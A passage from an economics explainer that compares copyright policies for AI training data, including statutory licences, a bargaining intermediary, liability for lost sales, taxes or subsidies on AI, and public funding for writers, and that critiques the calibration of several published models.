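Users pay for the licence, because the model assumes that AI firms compete hard and so pass the royalty on. If running costs of $0.24 billion are 10 per cent of royalties, royalties are about $2.4 billion, or roughly half of AI firms' sales. The average price of AI about doubles, and the firms keep nearly as much as before. Peukert recommends a modest royalty. This one is small relative to the users' gain but very large relative to the firms' revenue. In Europe, users would be paying European creators through AI companies that are mostly foreign.

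The licensing row describes sellers with far more market power than any that exist. Its running costs imply royalties of about $38 billion, or 97 per cent of AI firms' sales, whereas publishers' known deals since 2023 total about $3 billion. The loss in that row therefore comes from users paying too much, not from the harm Peukert expects from real licensing, in which most owners never reach a deal and developers end up with incomplete text.

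The total for that row also seems to subtract the running costs twice. The creators' gain in the table, about $32 billion, already has them taken off, since it equals $38 billion in royalties minus $3.8 billion in running costs and about $2.2 billion for making the extra works. Subtracting the running costs only once raises the total to about $88.4 billion and reduces the statutory licence's lead from $14.2 billion to $10.6 billion, but the ranking of the rules stays the same.

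### How far to trust the $98.8 billion

Most of the licence's advantage over a free exception depends on m, which is how strongly the AI's value depends on new work. Nobody has measured m, and Peukert assumes it is 0.5. In the model, total gains rise with the square of the AI's value, because a better AI attracts more users and gives each of them more. With m at 0.5, a 21.4 per cent fall in new work cuts total gains by 21.4 per cent, from about $101.5 billion to $79.8 billion. If m were 0.05, the exception would yield about $99 billion and the licence would have no advantage.

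The 21.4 per cent figure is also uncertain because it comes from photographers on Unsplash, who are a poor guide to paid writers. Using the 10 per cent fall among Pixiv's illustrators instead would reduce the licence's advantage over the exception from $19 billion to about $9 billion. If writers' output held steady, as the output of human-written books on Amazon has, the royalty would add costs without correcting any shortfall.

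Newer data would probably strengthen the case for the licence. Peukert infers American AI revenue of about $2.25 billion from OpenAI's worldwide sales, but cites an industry estimate of $7 billion. At $7 billion, a royalty of about a quarter of sales would raise the same fund. Sales have grown since 2025, so the rate would now be lower still.

The $2.2 billion estimate of the bill for new work is less reliable than the estimate of AI's value to users. Peukert takes the cost of a new work from an estimate for songs, $1.64 in 2025 prices, whereas the water article cost $600. The stock has no natural unit, so the calibration sets it to about 404, the same number as the dollar value that the keenest users put on AI. A different unit would give a different bill. By the model's formulas, however, a free exception would do better only if the bill were more than about eight times as large.

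Another assumption in the model is that the fund pays only for works that would not otherwise be made. A collecting society, which gathers royalties and divides them among its members, has no way to identify those works. If it paid every creator at the same rate, including for the 79 per cent of work that people would have made anyway, the fund would need to be nearly five times as large, or about $10 billion. Most of that money, which users would pay, would go to creators without adding any new work.

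Peukert sets the royalty to cover only the cost of creators' extra work, so the licence is meant to leave them with almost no net gain, just $3 million a year. But his totals leave out the sales that creators lose to AI, so a novelist whose income has halved because of it counts as having lost nothing. They also leave out what readers gain from new works, which matter in the model only as material for AI. Including those gains would strengthen the case for paying writers.

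### Why individual rights can underpay original writers

In Peukert's licensing market, sellers are paid too much. Dai and colleagues find that sellers are paid too little, because they assume a dominant AI firm sets the price. Evidence from existing deals fits their assumption better, at least for ordinary text.

Suppose each hour an original writer works is worth $100 to the firm, and that her first hour costs her $10 and each later hour costs her $10 more than the one before. Ten hours is the best outcome overall, because the tenth hour costs her as much as it is worth to the firm. She works until another hour would cost her more than the firm pays, so the firm has to pay $100 an hour to get all ten.

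| Hourly price | Hours she works | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | $0 |
| $60 | 6 | $240 |
| $50 | 5 | $250 |
| $40 | 4 | $240 |

The firm therefore offers $50 and gets half as much work as would be best. Together, she and the firm gain $375 instead of $500. Her legal right is secure and bargaining costs nothing, but neither gives her any influence over the price.

Writers who mostly repeat common opinion lose less work than the original writer does. The firm stops buying when another hour is worth twice what it costs the writer. Every hour of the original writer's work is worth the same $100, so the firm stops at half the best amount. Conventional writers' work overlaps, so another hour of it is worth little when there is plenty and much more when there is less. In a large market made up entirely of such writers, cutting their work to 79 per cent of the best amount raises the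 value of another hour by about 59 per cent and lowers its cost by 21 per cent. That hour is then worth twice what it costs, so the firm stops there.

Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty. An original writer's effort falls further below the level that would be best for everyone than a conventional writer's does, so the firm loses more of the writing that is hardest to replace. The firm may still pay the original writer more per hour.

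The model exaggerates how much writers depend on AI firms. It assumes writers have no other income, so they write nothing when the firm takes their text for free. In practice, novelists still earn money from readers, and many people write without pay. The result applies better to writing that developers would have to pay for, such as investigations that newspapers can no longer afford.

### An intermediary that bargains for everyone

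Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that represents all the writers and charges in two parts. In the example, it sets the hourly price at $100, so the writer works ten hours and produces text worth $1,000. Because that price alone would leave the firm with no profit, the intermediary gives the firm a fixed discount of $250 and deducts the same amount from the writer's pay. If the two sides bargain equally well, the firm pays $750 and gains $250, as before. The writer's effort costs her $500, so she also gains $250, twice her gain without the intermediary.

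When there are many writers, the intermediary divides the writers' gain according to how much each one's work adds to the value of the whole collection. A writer who repeats what others have said adds little and gets a small share. Music societies such as ASCAP and BMI in the United States already bargain for many owners, but Dai and colleagues say these societies mainly serve to save the cost of many small negotiations. An intermediary for AI training would also have to offset the buyer's power and pay more for originality.

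The proposal assumes that the intermediary knows how original each work is. Past sales offer some guide to a fair price for existing kinds of writing, but that guide disappears if AI firms become the main buyers of new text. The intermediary would need a legal right to refuse access and probably an exemption from American competition law. Dai and colleagues leave open whether writers would have to join.

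A fund that cannot measure originality may pay by volume, as the picture library Shutterstock does when it shares its AI licensing income with contributors. Paying by volume gives people a reason to submit generated work in bulk. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, suggests that platforms instead pay extra for subjects in short supply, which requires no AI detector.

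Suppose local government attracts 4 per cent of a site's readers but accounts for 1 per cent of its posts, while travel attracts 10 per cent of readers and accounts for 40 per cent of posts. In one version of Chaimanowong's model, a post about local government earns twice the average and one about travel earns half. The platform raises the reward for scarce subjects until writing by hand pays. This works in the model because people who use AI must accept whatever it produces. In reality, they can ask for an article on any scarce subject, so the scheme protects human writing only on subjects that AI cannot write about accurately.

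### Paying for lost sales afterwards

Another approach lets developers train on everything but requires them to compensate the people they harm. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) compares this approach with strict copyright and with no copyright. In the paper's model, AI harms creators through leakage, which is the chance that an AI user can get the content of a work without buying it.

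Gans finds that copyright is better than no protection when an AI developer and the owner of a work can negotiate, as they might over a chatbot about a single television series. They agree on the same use of the work with or without copyright, but copyright gives the owner a larger payment and so a stronger reason to make something good. He includes many retrieval systems among these cases because their sources are identifiable.

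Developers cannot negotiate over each of the millions of works in a large training set. Copyright then keeps the works out of training, while no protection discourages creators. With particular cost functions, Gans finds that no protection is better if

benefit of good content to training > L² ÷ [2 × (1 − L)],

where L is the average leakage. The right-hand side is 0.025 when L is 0.2 and 1.6 when L is 0.8, so the case for free training weakens quickly as the harm to sales grows.

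Liability after the event can do better than either rule. Suppose the law makes developers liable when leakage exceeds 10 per cent, and a textbook would earn $100,000 without AI. If leakage is 30 per cent, the developer repays the full $30,000 loss. If it is 5 per cent, the publisher bears the $5,000 loss. The book can be used for training in either case. With a threshold close to zero, creators have the same incentive as under strict copyright, provided the developer earns enough to pay the damages. The journal version of the paper, Gans (2026), focuses on cases where negotiation is impossible and reaches the same conclusion about liability.

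The drawback of liability is that someone has to prove the loss. Gans's formula covers lost sales of a work whose contents appear in the model's output, but not the sales that other thrillers lose when readers choose a generated one. Even where one work's loss is clear, the amount may be too small to claim. At the displacement rate from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the newspaper would be owed $66 for the water article, less than the cost of a lawyer's letter. Liability therefore suits large publishers with good sales records better than it suits most writers.

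### Taxing or subsidising AI

A government could also influence training data through the price of AI. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models businesses that choose between AI and human labour, and whose work adds to the data that later AI systems learn from. AI work adds less new information than human work, but no business takes account of the damage to the shared data. In the model, when AI suddenly becomes cheaper, nearly all businesses adopt it, the data deteriorate, and about a quarter of the businesses later return to human labour.

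If AI firms compete, too many businesses use AI, so the government should tax it. A single AI company that plans ahead charges high prices, partly to protect the quality of its own future data, and so restricts AI use more than would be best. The right policy is then a subsidy, starting at about 11 per cent of the price and falling to about 3 per cent. If there were a few firms that considered only current profits, a tax would still be the right policy.

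The choice between tax and subsidy therefore depends on how much developers compete and how far ahead they plan. Several large companies now compete, which seems closer to the conditions that favor a tax. Competition makes Peukert's royalty less harmful, because firms with thin profit margins distort prices less.

*Generative AI and Data Quality* infers that AI work carries only 8 per cent as much new information as human work. This figure, which sets the size of the data problem in the paper's model, comes from experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained image generators on their own output. Developers who keep the original data avoid much of the damage from such training, as the experiments on model collapse showed. The paper also notes that newer reasoning models may produce more new information. If AI work is informative enough, as when a program learns the board game Go by playing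 against itself, a subsidy is warranted in the model even under competition.

A tax would reduce the amount of generated text and leave more work to people, but it would not pay any writer directly unless the government spent the proceeds on writing.

### Public money and unpaid contributors

Peukert considers subsidies and prizes as alternatives to a royalty. He objects that they need a permanent public budget and a central funder with detailed information about what to fund, whereas a royalty grows automatically with AI sales. But he accepts that subsidies may work better where royalties are expensive to collect or creators hardly respond to them.

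Public funding can also pay for particular works that would not otherwise exist. The $2.2 billion that Peukert's licence spends on new work would pay for about 3.7 million articles at $600 each. Unlike exclusive licences, a fund could let every reader and developer use the results by requiring authors to publish openly. The risk is political, because a reporter who investigates a public body should not depend on it for her wages, and a later government could cut the budget. An independent board and funding fixed for several years would reduce that risk but not remove it.

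None of these rules does much for people who write without pay. An exception gives them nothing. Under opt-in licensing, the money often goes to the site that holds their posts, as it does with Reddit. Liability for lost sales doesn't help a forum user who sells nothing.

A statutory licence could include anonymous contributors, but the payments would be tiny. Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens of usable text, growing by 5 per cent a year, implies about 15 trillion new tokens annually. If a $2.2 billion fund paid the same amount for each new token, a 200-word forum answer would earn about 4 cents. Finding the author and sending the money would cost more than that. Peukert's 10 per cent figure for running costs comes from 19 European collecting societies, most of which serve music or photocopying, and it would be much harder to pay millions of anonymous contributors.

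Larger payments might not bring the contributors back either. Peukert cites evidence that payment can weaken people's willingness to do things for their own sake, though most of that evidence concerns volunteering, civic duty and giving blood. Artists, by contrast, spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. People who answer strangers' questions are probably more like volunteers than artists, and Gans's model of forums suggests that payment would also give each of them more reason to wait for someone else to answer.

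Public money, or a share of a statutory fund, could instead go to the sites to pay for servers, moderators and help for newcomers. That would keep a forum open for people who still want to use it, but it would not bring back the questions people now ask a chatbot.
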